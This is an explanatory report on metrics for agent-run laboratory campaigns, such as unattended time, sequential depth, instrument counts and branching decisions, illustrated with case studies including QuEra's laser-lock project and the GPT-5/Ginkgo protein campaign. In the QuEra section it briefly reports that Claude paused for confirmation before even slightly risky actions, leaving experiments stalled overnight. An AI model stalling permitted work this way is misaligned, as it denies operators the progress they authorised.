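# Measuring growth in the length and complexity of agent-run laboratory campaigns, 2023 to 2026

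## What is an agent-run experimental campaign, and what can be counted in it?

An agent-run experimental campaign is a series of laboratory experiments towards one stated goal, such as a higher reaction yield, in which a language model chooses at least some of the experiments and machines carry most of them out. As an agent, the model picks an action, performs it through a tool and uses the outcome to pick the next one. Self-driving laboratories, which join automated equipment to software that chooses the next experiment from earlier results, have a much longer history than language models. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, trace the groundwork to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s that predicted chemical structures from measurements, and describe a 1982 system that adjusted its own settings to separate chemical mixtures better. In 2009 Ross King's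 group reported on Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. In 2023 Coscientist brought language models into this work, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to search documentation, write code and run chemistry experiments on automated equipment. Assessments of how far such systems have advanced since then depend on what is counted.

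### How a campaign runs

King divides the cycle of a self-driving laboratory into seven steps. The system keeps a record of current knowledge, selects one or more experiments, turns the selection into a protocol for the machines, runs it, analyses the data, updates the record and starts again. The planner selects the experiments. In chemistry, the planner is often a Bayesian optimisation algorithm, which fits a statistical model to all the results so far. The model predicts the outcome of each untried set of conditions and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the algorithm picks the conditions that look most promising or most informative. A language model can also serve as the planner, proposing experiments based on its training and the results it is given.

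Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, combined the two kinds of planner. One of their campaigns aimed to raise the yield of a known reaction on a flow-chemistry platform, a machine that pumps reagents through a small reactor and measures what comes out. An operator supplied files listing the available chemicals and the permitted ranges. The agent turned these into a search space with seven parameters and picked six varied experiments to start from. A specialist agent working under it wrote a program that repeatedly got a suggested experiment from the Bayesian optimiser, sent it to the platform, waited for the measured yield and passed the yield back to the optimiser. While the program ran, the main agent could remain inactive until a monitoring system reactivated it for something that needed interpretation.

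A bridge service on the robot's computer checked each request the program sent to the pumps and rejected any the hardware could not carry out. It also kept the chemistry from starting until a technician on site had certified that the vials were where the software assumed. Over five days the campaign produced 23 valid experiments, and the best yield rose from 30% among the six starting experiments to 59%. Measurements arrived roughly once an hour, and the platform ran unattended overnight.

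The instruments can be in a different building from the planner. A cloud laboratory, for example, is an automated facility that users operate remotely by submitting experiments as code and receiving data. The setup is a closed loop if results reach the planner and new designs reach the instruments without a person in between, regardless of where the instruments are.

Errors in the results sent back from the instruments can spoil a campaign without stopping it. Möller and colleagues ran a second campaign to find a liquid whose droplets meet a surface at a chosen angle. A light behind the droplet had shifted slightly, so the image software lost the droplet's outline, and the program logged each missing measurement as 180°, a very poor score. As a result, the optimiser avoided mixtures close to the best ones it had found. When the agent reviewed the results, it noticed how the missing measurements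 had been logged and proposed restarting from the valid data, which the operator approved. A human experimenter found the shifted light, because the agent had no sensor data that would have revealed it.

### Automation and autonomy

Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, complain that people often confuse automation with autonomy. Automation means that machines carry out the steps of an experiment, and autonomy means that machines choose them. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, gives the example of a robot that changes samples 100 times a second, which is highly automated but has no autonomy if it follows a rigid script. If the sample degrades halfway through, the script keeps running and fills the disk with worthless data.

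The reverse case exists too. An algorithm can choose every experiment while people do all the pipetting.

*Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) defines autonomy more strictly, as automation that keeps working independently and resiliently in a complex open environment. By that standard, a system that picks good experiments but halts at the first air bubble is not very autonomous. The requirement is reasonable, but resilience is harder to judge from a published paper than the system's choices are. It mostly has to be inferred from how long the system ran before someone had to help.

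### Degrees of autonomy and operational lifetime

In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) make the most useful attempt to turn all this into reportable quantities. They distinguish four degrees of laboratory autonomy, based on where people have to intervene in the experimental loop.

- In a *piecewise* system the algorithm and the equipment have no direct connection. A scientist carries the data to the algorithm and the algorithm's choice back to the equipment. This is slow, but it lets the scientist catch absurd suggestions, which makes it attractive when each experiment is expensive.
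- In a *semi-closed-loop* system the algorithm and the equipment do communicate, but a person still performs some step in each cycle, typically taking a measurement afterwards or resetting the apparatus.
- A *closed-loop* system runs the experiments, resets itself, collects and analyses the data and selects the next experiment with no human help.
- A *self-motivated* system would also set its own scientific objectives. Volk and Abolhasani knew of no platform that had reached this degree.

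A campaign can change category while it runs. The five-day campaign of Möller and colleagues ran as a closed loop overnight, but during the campaign the operator changed its objective from a balance of yield and resource use to yield alone. The operator had asked only for "greener" conditions, and the agent wrote the formula that scored them. The goal was still a human one, although the agent defined more of it than an ordinary optimiser does.

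The second metric is operational lifetime, the total time for which a platform can conduct experiments. Volk and Abolhasani want it in four forms: demonstrated unassisted, demonstrated assisted, theoretical unassisted and theoretical assisted. A demonstrated lifetime is what the platform achieved, and a theoretical lifetime is what it could achieve without incidental limits such as the volume of chemicals loaded that day. An unassisted lifetime runs until a person has to intervene, while an assisted lifetime includes the time gained when people refill or repair the platform.

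Their own microdroplet reactor shows how much the choice matters. One of its ingredients degraded within two days, so somebody had to prepare a fresh supply every two days. Apart from that, the reactor could run for a month without stopping or cleaning. Its demonstrated unassisted lifetime was therefore two days, and its demonstrated assisted lifetime was up to a month, about fifteen times longer. Comparing one laboratory's unassisted lifetime with another's later assisted lifetime could therefore show large growth even if the reactors had not improved. Theoretical lifetimes are longer still. Most microfluidic studies demonstrate lifetimes of hours, but many of those systems could in principle run more or less indefinitely. The reactor's two-day limit also came from the shelf life of a chemical, so a better planner would not have extended it.

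Throughput, another of their metrics, shows the same gap between possible and actual performance. The reactor could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but took closer to 100 when the reactions under study were slow. Their metrics also include experimental precision, material use, the range of conditions a platform can reach, and how efficiently it finds good ones. Few papers reported such figures. Of the 17 studies that Volk and Abolhasani surveyed, 71% gave no data on precision, and none gave quantitative data on the range of accessible conditions.

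### Why a level cannot measure growth

A simpler approach is to rate each laboratory by its level of automation. Beal and Rogers adapted the car industry's six levels for self-driving cars to synthetic biology. At Level 0, people do almost everything. At Level 3, the machine runs several cycles of designing, building and testing by itself, and people step in when something unexpected happens or a batch ends. At Level 4, the machine also executes all protocols and does routine analysis. At Level 5, people only set goals and receive results.

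Many others have since drawn up their own scales, and the levels do not match. For Fox and Martens, Level 3 means that people operate the laboratory remotely while still directing the experimental strategy, which is very different from what Beal and Rogers mean by it. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, at Level 4 and add that nobody has yet achieved Level 5. Le Houx puts it at Level 5. The University of Liverpool's mobile robotic chemist, a robot that moves around a laboratory operating the equipment, is at Level 3 on two of these scales and at the equivalent of Level 4 in Mroz, Basford and colleagues' *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* (2025).

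Even if everyone agreed on one scale, levels would be unsuitable for measuring growth. They are ranks with no unit between them, so they cannot have a doubling time. They are also too coarse. Tobias and Wahab place most present-day self-driving laboratories at Level 3, but by their reckoning the 1982 separation system and a reaction optimiser from 1988 already met the criteria for that level, so the scale shows almost no change over more than four decades.

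A precise definition brings a different difficulty. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, compute the level of an agent in a given piece of work as

level = 1 + C_comp + C_phys + C_sci

where each C equals 1 if the agent closes a certain feedback loop (computational, physical or agenda-setting) with no mandatory human gate inside it, and 0 otherwise. A mandatory gate is a human step without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue. Monitoring does not count, and neither does the ability to press an emergency stop. This is admirably clear, but it makes the level hostage to a single signature. AutoLabs, a system that writes and corrects its own instructions for laboratory hardware, drops from L3 to L2 because a person must verify the instructions before the hardware runs. The technician's check of the vials in the flow-chemistry campaign might have the same effect, depending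 on whether one regards it as a gate or as part of setting up. A laboratory that adds a safety check would go down a level while doing exactly the same science.

King, who has his own six-level classification, insists that autonomy be reported separately from scale, reliability and capability. This is good advice, and it is a reason to use several separate counts rather than levels.

### Four quantities to count

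According to Li and colleagues, the risk from such agents depends on their operational authority, the substances and equipment they can access, and whether anyone can undo their actions. Counts repeated over the years would show risk analysts how fast that authority is growing and how much skilled human labour a malicious user could do without. Software agents have a single measure, the task horizon, which is the length of task (in human expert time) that an agent has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. Laboratory campaigns have no equivalent measure, so analysts must rely on four rougher proxies.

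*Unattended time* is the longest stretch of a campaign between two interventions. An intervention is any human action, physical or remote, that the campaign needed in order to continue or that changed its course. Many interventions are housekeeping. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) lists refilling consumables, cleaning, and dealing with bubbles and pipetting errors among the jobs that automated laboratories still leave to people. Interventions can also be remote. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), operators steered a robot arm with a 3D mouse to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a dropped vial. Each rescue ends a stretch of unattended time because the run would have stayed stuck without it. Watching alone is not an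 intervention, so unattended time can include hours with a person in the room.

Unattended time is close to Volk and Abolhasani's demonstrated unassisted lifetime, except that the count also stops when a human makes a decision. It can be much shorter than the campaign. The flow-chemistry campaign lasted five days, but at roughly one measurement an hour, its 23 valid runs and the three that failed in analysis account for little more than one day.

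Some human interventions happen only once. *MatHarness* (2026), which concerns computer simulations of materials, splits the human contribution into H = H_cap + H_run. H_cap covers corrections that become part of the system's reusable instructions and so don't need repeating. H_run covers the goal-setting and steering that every run requires. This split is fair to a system that improves with use, but researchers could also count an awkward rescue under H_cap, so they should report both terms for a campaign.

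The second proxy has two parts, the number of experiments and the *sequential depth*. A round is a batch of experiments designed together, before any of its results are known. Sequential depth is the number of rounds in the longest chain in which each round after the first was designed from the results of the one before. If an agent fills one 96-well plate per round for six rounds, and designs each new plate from the results of the previous one, it runs 6 × 96 = 576 experiments at a sequential depth of six. If it had designed all six plates before running any of them, the count would still be 576 but the depth would be one. Two independent chains of three plates each would give a depth of three. A machine that tested 576 samples one at a time, using each result to design the next test, would reach a depth of 576. Repeats complicate the experiment count, because if every condition occupies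 three wells, the 576 experiments cover only 192 conditions.

Additional rounds add depth to a campaign only if their designs depend on earlier results, which can't be assumed with language models. Möller and colleagues cite a test by Gupta and colleagues, who replaced the measured outcomes with randomly shuffled ones and found that the agent performed about as well as before, because it had been choosing from prior knowledge. Such a campaign effectively has a depth of one, even if it runs for many rounds.

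The *instrument count* is the number of distinct types of device that one system coordinates in one campaign. If a liquid handler, an incubator, a plate reader and a robotic arm process the six plates, the count is four, and adding a second liquid handler does not change it. The count depends on which components are treated as separate devices, so comparisons between laboratories need a single counting rule. For example, Tobias and Wahab describe a chemistry platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a liquid handler, a chromatograph, a robotic arm, a plate reader, a storage unit and a reactor. That makes six types, or eight if the heater-shaker on the liquid handler and the fraction collector on the chromatograph count separately.

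A *branching decision* is a choice, based on results, that changes what the campaign does next. Strictly, every new set of conditions from an optimiser qualifies, but counting those would largely repeat the sequential depth. The informative decisions change the plan itself, such as by dropping a family of candidates after the third plate, widening the search, repeating a suspect measurement or stopping early. It also matters who made each decision. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the operator made a branching decision by telling the agent to pursue yield alone. In the droplet campaign, the agent proposed starting afresh from the valid data, but the authority to do so rested with the operator, who agreed. Li and colleagues propose quantifying this by dividing the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. A campaign with 20 such decisions, five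 of which required a person's approval, scores 0.25. The ratio depends on what its authors consider consequential, and an agent that makes many trivial decisions by itself can lower it without gaining any real authority.

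## How long do laboratories run without a person?

Automated laboratories ran for days or weeks at a time before anyone put a language-model agent in charge of one. Any claim that agents have lengthened unattended time has to use those earlier runs as the baseline.

### Long runs before language-model agents

In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported that their mobile robotic chemist had carried out 688 experiments in eight days, about one every 17 minutes, day and night. The robot was looking for better photocatalysts, which use light to drive a reaction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) says its search space had ten dimensions, so up to ten quantities could differ between mixtures. An optimisation algorithm used the results to pick later mixtures.

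Three years later, Berkeley's A-Lab ran for 17 days. It combined robots and automated measurement with computational predictions, knowledge extracted from the literature and active learning, which picks experiments expected to improve a model. Its 2023 paper in *Nature* reported making dozens of new materials. As Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts, outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed. Part of the dispute concerned phase identification, or working out which crystalline compounds a powder contains.

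The correction doesn't shorten the 17 days, because the robots handled the powders regardless of what they contained. But the A-Lab also used its readings of the powders to guide later experiments, and the number of hours doesn't measure whether those readings were right.

The figures of eight and 17 days are the lengths of whole campaigns, so they are upper limits on unattended time. If someone in Liverpool had freed a stuck vial at the end of the third day, the campaign would still have lasted eight days, but the longest unattended stretch would have been five. The gap can be much wider, as it was for the microdroplet reactor of Volk and Abolhasani. Even with a generous allowance for such interventions, the baseline is still measured in days, so lasting a week does not by itself make an agent-run campaign an advance.

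Neither system was built mainly to run for long periods. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) classifies both as self-driving laboratories and reserves the term "dark laboratories" for systems meant to keep running when faults occur.

### Slow chemistry and long hours

Some runs are long mainly because the chemistry is slow. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes the making of a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory that looks for solvents in which charged battery molecules survive. The group had previously tracked the decay of such molecules by their magnetic signal, one sample at a time. Fifteen combinations took four months of instrument time, with only infrequent supervision.

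The four-month run was about seven times as long as the A-Lab's 17 days, but its automation was trivial. People filled the tubes by hand, and the instrument then repeated one measurement while the sample decayed. The best materials had the longest runs because more stable molecules had to be measured for longer.

The group later tried gas chromatography, which separates the products of a reaction so that a detector can measure each one. The run took 50 days and 500 injections. Each separation took 15 minutes, so the instrument was busy for about 125 of the 1,200 hours. The final design used two plate readers, which measure hundreds of small wells in parallel. It could handle 768 samples a week, about 50 times as many as the magnetic method had managed in four months. The laboratory would still appear to have got worse if it were ranked by hours per run.

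Incubation has the same effect in biology. Leaving a plate of cells in an incubator overnight can add twelve hours to a campaign but only two robot actions, putting the plate in and taking it out.

Waiting does carry some risk. At Argonne, air seeped into the vials through seals that the sampling needle had punctured, and the researchers had to split the run into batches of freshly prepared samples. Leaks, evaporation and instrument drift become more likely as the hours pass, whereas jams and dropped vials depend more on how many actions the machines perform. A run's length therefore means little without the number of steps in it. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that reports of throughput also state the duration of each batch, the number of devices working in parallel and the cost of failed attempts and retries. These details would also show how much of a run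 was spent waiting.

### The arithmetic of unaided runs

Counting steps makes it possible to work out how reliable a laboratory must be. Suppose that each step, such as moving a vial or taking a reading, needs human help with probability q, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing n steps without help is then

P(n) = (1 − q)^n

If one step in 1,000 needs help, q is 0.001, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of finishing unaided. Nearly two in three such runs would need help at least once.

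Setting P(n) to one half gives a run length of roughly 0.693/q steps, which the laboratory completes unaided half the time. For that length to be 11,000 steps, q has to be about 0.00006, or one rescue in every 16,000 steps.

| Steps that need help | Run length completed unaided half the time | Run length completed unaided nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 steps | 105 steps |
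| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 steps | 1,050 steps |
| 1 in 16,000 | 11,000 steps | 1,700 steps |

A laboratory must halve q to double the length of run it can complete at a given success rate. Runs that must succeed 90% of the time can be only about a seventh as long as runs that must succeed 50% of the time.

Record runs are a poor guide to either figure. With q at 0.001, about one run in 20 would pass 3,000 steps by chance, which is more than four times the typical length. If laboratories publish their best runs, the published lengths will overstate how long their runs typically last.

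A single success is also weak evidence. Even if nobody had touched the Liverpool robot during its 688 experiments, the true chance of needing help could have been as high as 0.44% per experiment, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a second campaign of the same size would finish unaided about one time in 20.

A laboratory can reduce q in two ways, by having fewer faults or by clearing more of them itself. If f is the probability of a fault at each step and r is the share of faults that the system clears without a person, then

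q = f × (1 − r)

With one fault per 1,000 steps and no self-repair, the typical unaided run is about 690 steps. If the system can clear nine faults in ten, the typical run grows to about 6,900 steps. An agent could therefore lengthen unattended runs tenfold by clearing faults, even if it can't make parts such as the gripper more reliable.

### An agent that wrote its own replacement

The best measurements of such an improvement come from a laser at QuEra, which builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. The lasers must stay at very precise frequencies, so a feedback system holds, or "locks", each one at its frequency. When the lock fails badly, the machine stops, and an expert needs five to ten minutes to restore it, sometimes after driving to the laboratory in the middle of the night.

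Four specialists spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, according to QuEra (2026). *Model Hardware Standard*, an account of the project by the technology company noze, reports that the script succeeded in 58% of attempts and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra then gave the problem to Claude, a language model, through a new standard for connecting agents to instruments.

Claude worked in four roles, each filled by a fresh instance. One instance proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on a live test laser, and a fourth read the log and decided what to change. The cycle ran unattended overnight for hundreds of passes. By morning the script succeeded 96% of the time on the development tests and took about six seconds. The old script followed a fixed sequence of actions, but the new one read the instruments first and adjusted only what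 seemed wrong.

QuEra tested the finished script with no agent involved. Engineers disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, and gave the script no information about what they had done. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the script recovered the lock in 695 of the 700 trials. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the simpler faults and 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. Over the weeks of the project, the laser also jumped spontaneously to a wrong frequency 43 times, and the automatic recovery worked every time.

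In the formula, r rose from 0.58 to 0.993, so the share of faults left for a person fell from 42% to 0.7%, a factor of about 60. Before QuEra improved the lock itself, the unattended lock dropped 1.6 times an hour. At that rate the old script would have needed human help about every hour and a half, and the new one about every 88 hours. These estimates are rough because spontaneous drops may not resemble the seven induced kinds, and a second attempt might succeed where the first had failed.

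The agent also reduced f by tuning the 12 settings that control the quality of the lock, in 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours by noze's count. In a test of roughly 19 hours afterwards, the lock did not drop once. At the old rate of one drop every 38 minutes, it would have dropped about 30 times. The result implies, with 95% confidence, that the average time between drops had grown to at least six hours, though the test was too short to show that drops had stopped for good. Before-and-after figures of this kind are rare in accounts of laboratory agents.

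How much of this counts as agent autonomy is debatable. The recovery script is an ordinary program, so its long unattended operation shows that the agent builds good tools. The agent itself ran unattended only overnight, and QuEra's engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof. Claude also tended to stop and ask for confirmation before any action it judged even slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night. Unattended time should end when a campaign stalls because it needs a person, so those paused hours should not count even though no one was there.

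The laser was also unusually well suited to trial and error, because each attempt takes seconds, uses up no samples, and can be checked against a reference measurement. The agent could therefore evaluate about 12,500 combinations of settings during tuning. Few chemistry or biology laboratories could run that many failed experiments.

The same model had more difficulty with liquids. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech asked Claude to optimise the handling of protein samples, which tend to foam. When foaming occurred, Claude first retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges that the researchers had to guide the model to recognise foaming as a physical failure rather than a software bug. Claude then followed their advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a set of reusable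 instructions.

### Where a constant q misleads

The simple formula gives each step the same chance of failing, whatever happened before it. But a retry that creates more foam, for example, makes the next step more likely to fail too.

Failures often share a cause. QuEra traced all five misses in its 700 trials to one condition of the test rig. At Argonne, a liquid-handling robot that was slightly misaligned with a plate's narrow wells picked up the whole plate while trying to draw more liquid. A misalignment like this puts every later transfer at risk until someone corrects it.

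Clustered failures change the chance of an unaided run even if the average failure rate stays the same. If a laboratory never needs help on half of its days and needs it at one step in 500 on the other half, the average is still one step in 1,000. But the chance of an unaided 1,000-step run is about 57%, instead of the 37% the formula predicts. On its bad days, the laboratory needs help twice as often as the average suggests.

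Steps also differ in difficulty. If 990 steps each fail once in 10,000 times and ten difficult ones each fail once in 20, the whole run succeeds about 54% of the time. If the ten difficult steps never failed, it would succeed about 91% of the time. An average failure rate across all the steps would not show which ones cause most of the failures, and adding another thousand easy steps would lower that average without making the run any more likely to finish.

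Some interventions are predictable. If a bottle holds enough reagent for 200 experiments, someone must refill it before the 201st, however reliable the robot is.

The planner can raise q by choosing unfamiliar experiments. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) argues that autonomy fails more often because the optimiser's decisions are physically impractical than because the optimiser is slightly inferior. Planners propose mixtures that clog the dispenser or set too early, or settings outside an instrument's working range. A q measured on familiar material would then be too low for an exploratory campaign. Learning tends to lower q, as with the reusable instructions at Genentech, so q might rise or fall during a campaign.

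For these reasons, a short reliability test can't safely substitute for a long run, but deliberately introducing faults can provide some of the missing evidence. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes displacing consumables, making grippers slip and interrupting communications, then comparing how well the system stops safely, retries or returns to an earlier state. It also recommends reporting worst-case results, because a good average can hide a rare but severe failure.

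In a small test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University induced six faults in an agent-operated set of instruments, including a missing plate and a disconnected camera. The system blocked operation in all six cases before any device moved. This is the right response for safety, but it ends the unattended run unless the system can then repair the fault. A laboratory judged only on unattended hours would therefore have a reason to make its checks less strict.

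### Help from a distance

By 2026 the A-Lab had an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, but the laboratory still needs people at night. Scientific American, which captions a photograph of the laboratory "no humans required", reports that work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and that the robots cannot always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

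The room is empty on such a night, but the unattended stretch ends as soon as the student does something that the campaign needs.

Cameras and remote controls could extend the time a laboratory runs with no one on site from one night to several weeks without reducing the number of times someone has to intervene. This would be a real gain for the students, since each intervention would take less effort. Laboratories should therefore report time with no one on site separately from time without anyone's help.

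Remote rescues can fail too. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, six people with little experience of remote control used a 3D mouse to steer a robot arm in 86 attempted rescues from staged faults. They succeeded 70.5% of the time when a single knob controlled every movement of the arm, and 80.4% when separate keys controlled some of the rotations. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. Rescues failed for reasons such as a collision or an overextended arm.

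In a second study, eight operators got considerably better with practice at steering the arm around obstacles and lining up two markers. Fewer than half of the attempts succeeded in each of the first two rounds, but by the sixth all eight operators succeeded. In a separate demonstration, an operator used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, tidy glassware and throw away sharp waste without anybody entering the workspace. If trained operators can do this routinely, most of the remaining interventions could be done remotely. Published accounts would then need to report remote interventions, because an empty laboratory would be little evidence that a campaign ran without human intervention.

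### What the intervention records show

Few campaigns are reported in enough detail to calculate unattended time. The flow-chemistry campaign that Möller and colleagues published in September 2026 has one of the fullest records. It lasted 128 hours, and the platform was occupied for 34 of them. The other 94 hours were idle, mostly because of nights and a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation. The platform sometimes ran unattended overnight, but not every night.

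The operator sent the agent 69 messages or instructions during the campaign, about two for every hour the platform was occupied. Not all of them were interventions. For example, after the first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, the operator asked the agent to investigate. The campaign continued while the agent examined the raw spectrum and concluded that the reaction had produced no detectable product. The instruction to pursue yield alone, however, did end an unattended stretch. Möller and colleagues also published the complete exchange between operator and agent, so others could classify each message and time the gaps.

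If an experiment failed before the analysis stage, the agent could retry it on its own, or pause the campaign and resume later. It also set up a supervisor program to halt the work after five consecutive results with zero yield or no detectable signal, since such a streak would suggest a broken instrument. Such a halt shortens unattended time, but it prevents a long run that produces no useful measurements.

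The same software ran under much closer supervision in the droplet campaign. The operator sent 11 messages in two hours and 38 minutes, or one every 14 minutes on average, because the instructions called for small increments with explicit approval. Unattended time therefore depends on how much freedom people give an agent as well as on how much it can handle, and a short time may reflect a cautious operator.

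Agents can reduce the time that equipment spends waiting for people to think. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis study by Andrew Cooper's group in which people spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning over 160 experiments, while a language model spent about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the agent's reasoning and tool use took a total of two hours and 16 minutes.

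That campaign was still shorter than the Liverpool robot's eight days and the A-Lab's 17, and it included far fewer experiments than the 688 in Liverpool. The chemistry and equipment were too different for a fair comparison, but these records contain no evidence that agents have made laboratory runs longer. There is better evidence that fault recovery has improved, though it comes mainly from one laser. In the flow-chemistry campaign, preparing the hardware took 45 hours, while faster reasoning could have saved at most a couple of hours.

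## How many experiments are run, and how many build on earlier results?

A count of experiments measures work done better than a count of hours, because it excludes idle time. But the count also rises when a laboratory switches to plates with more wells or buys a second robot, even if the planner ignores every result. Those changes don't increase sequential depth, the number of rounds that build on one another. A campaign that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 ran tens of thousands of experiments in only six rounds.

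### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture containing the working parts of broken-open cells, rather than in living cells. The mixture is hard to optimise by intuition because its many ingredients affect one another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had to find mixtures that produced a green fluorescent protein, a standard test case, at the lowest cost per gram.

GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. Each plate held 78 mixtures, each in four wells, plus controls. A program rejected any design the equipment could not carry out. Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston ran a selection of the rest and returned the results to GPT-5 as a data file. Ginkgo's staff wrote the machines' protocols and prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. Smith, Wong and colleagues divide the campaign into six steps in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the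 cost and titer*.

| Step | Plates | Distinct mixtures | What GPT-5 could draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Its training only |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Earlier results |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Earlier results, the internet and the paper that held the cost record |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | The same, plus the results of Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The same, plus the results of Step 4 |

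The campaign took six months. Its cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the published record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Those figures come from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. The same mixture made about ten times as much protein in the tubes as in the automated plates, probably because more oxygen reached it.

GPT-5 designed Step 0 without any data, so only five of the six steps were redesigns based on results. Step 0 used 146 of the 480 plates, so 30% of the plates did not build on earlier results. The sequential depth was six, and would have been six even if each step had used a single plate.

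### Four totals for one campaign

The total number of experiments is less certain than the depth. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 distinct mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 distinct mixtures on 480 plates in their results but give the larger figures in their discussion. They do not explain the difference in the main text.

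If the larger figures are right, most of the 100 extra plates were new experiments that the step-by-step account leaves out. The larger figures include about 6,500 more distinct mixtures, or 65 per extra plate, close to the average of 62 on the other 480 plates. The team did retest its best mixtures on other plates, but repeat tests add plates without adding distinct mixtures.

The number of measurements fits a count of 480 plates better than 580. Smith and colleagues report almost 150,000 data points. With 78 mixtures per plate and four wells per mixture, 480 plates would give 149,760 data points, while 580 would give 180,960.

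The smaller total, 29,527, also doesn't match the mixtures listed for the six steps, which add up to 28,008, or 1,519 fewer. Overlap between steps can't explain the difference, because counting a mixture in two steps would make the sum larger than the number of distinct mixtures.

This campaign ran about 28,000, 29,500, 36,000 or 150,000 experiments, depending on the source and the unit. The figure of 480 plates is the safest to use because it matches the step-by-step record. Plots of campaign size over time should count distinct conditions, because counting wells would make this campaign look about five times as large.

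### What people changed between rounds

GPT-5 was not the only source of improvement. While it redesigned the mixtures, the team changed the conditions in which it worked.

- **Materials.** During Step 0, GPT-5's notes pointed out large differences between copies of the same mixture, and Ginkgo's staff reformulated some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. The typical variation between copies fell from above 40% on some early plates to a median of 17%. After Step 2, the staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract.
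- **Available reagents.** GPT-5 kept suggesting ingredients that were not on its list. The team asked it to rank them, bought those on the market and made them available for Step 2 or Step 3.
- **Tools.** From Step 3, GPT-5 had internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and the program that checked its designs.
- **Information.** Also from Step 3, it received the paper describing the previous record, along with raw measurements, results from the controls, dispensing errors and actual incubation times.
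- **Selection of designs.** A second language model scored the valid designs in Steps 0 to 2. The team chose among them at random in Steps 3 and 4, and in Step 5 scored GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts.

The biggest improvement came at Step 3, right after the team changed the materials, tools and information all at once, and Smith and colleagues credit the combination. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that Michael Jewett, whose group held the record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. However, GPT-5 had already suggested one of the record's main cost savings before it was given the paper. Some of its good ideas therefore came from its training, so they are not evidence that it learned from the experiments.

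The best cost fell at every step, but some of that could be luck. Suppose that the designs had not improved at all and every mixture came from the same pool. The best mixture from Steps 0 and 1 combined would still have come from Step 1 with a probability of

1,656 / (7,502 + 1,656) = 18%

Step 2 would then have had a 28% chance of beating both, so the chance of two records in a row was about 5%. Either GPT-5's designs or the ingredients probably did improve in those steps. After the change of materials, the chances of a new best by luck alone were 57% for Step 4 and 51% for Step 5, because each step tested more mixtures than the one before. Two records in a row would have happened by luck 29% of the time. Comparing the typical mixtures in each step would give much better evidence of learning than comparing the best ones.

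A more direct test would be to give GPT-5 shuffled results, as Gupta and colleagues did with another agent, and see whether its next designs got worse. Smith and colleagues report no such test, so six is only the campaign's nominal depth, and its effective depth could be lower.

### Smaller campaigns

*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated biology laboratory at the University of Illinois that ran four rounds of experiments in four weeks on each of two enzymes. It tested 446 variants of one and 448 of the other. The best variants were about 16 and 26 times as active as the natural enzymes.

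The first 180 variants of each enzyme came from a protein language model, which is trained on protein sequences instead of text, and a statistical model of related proteins. From the second round on, a regression model trained on the measured activities picked about 90 variants per round. A conversational language model was part of the user interface but chose none of these designs. Users describe what they need in English, and the interface runs the programs for them, a coauthor told the Illinois News Bureau.

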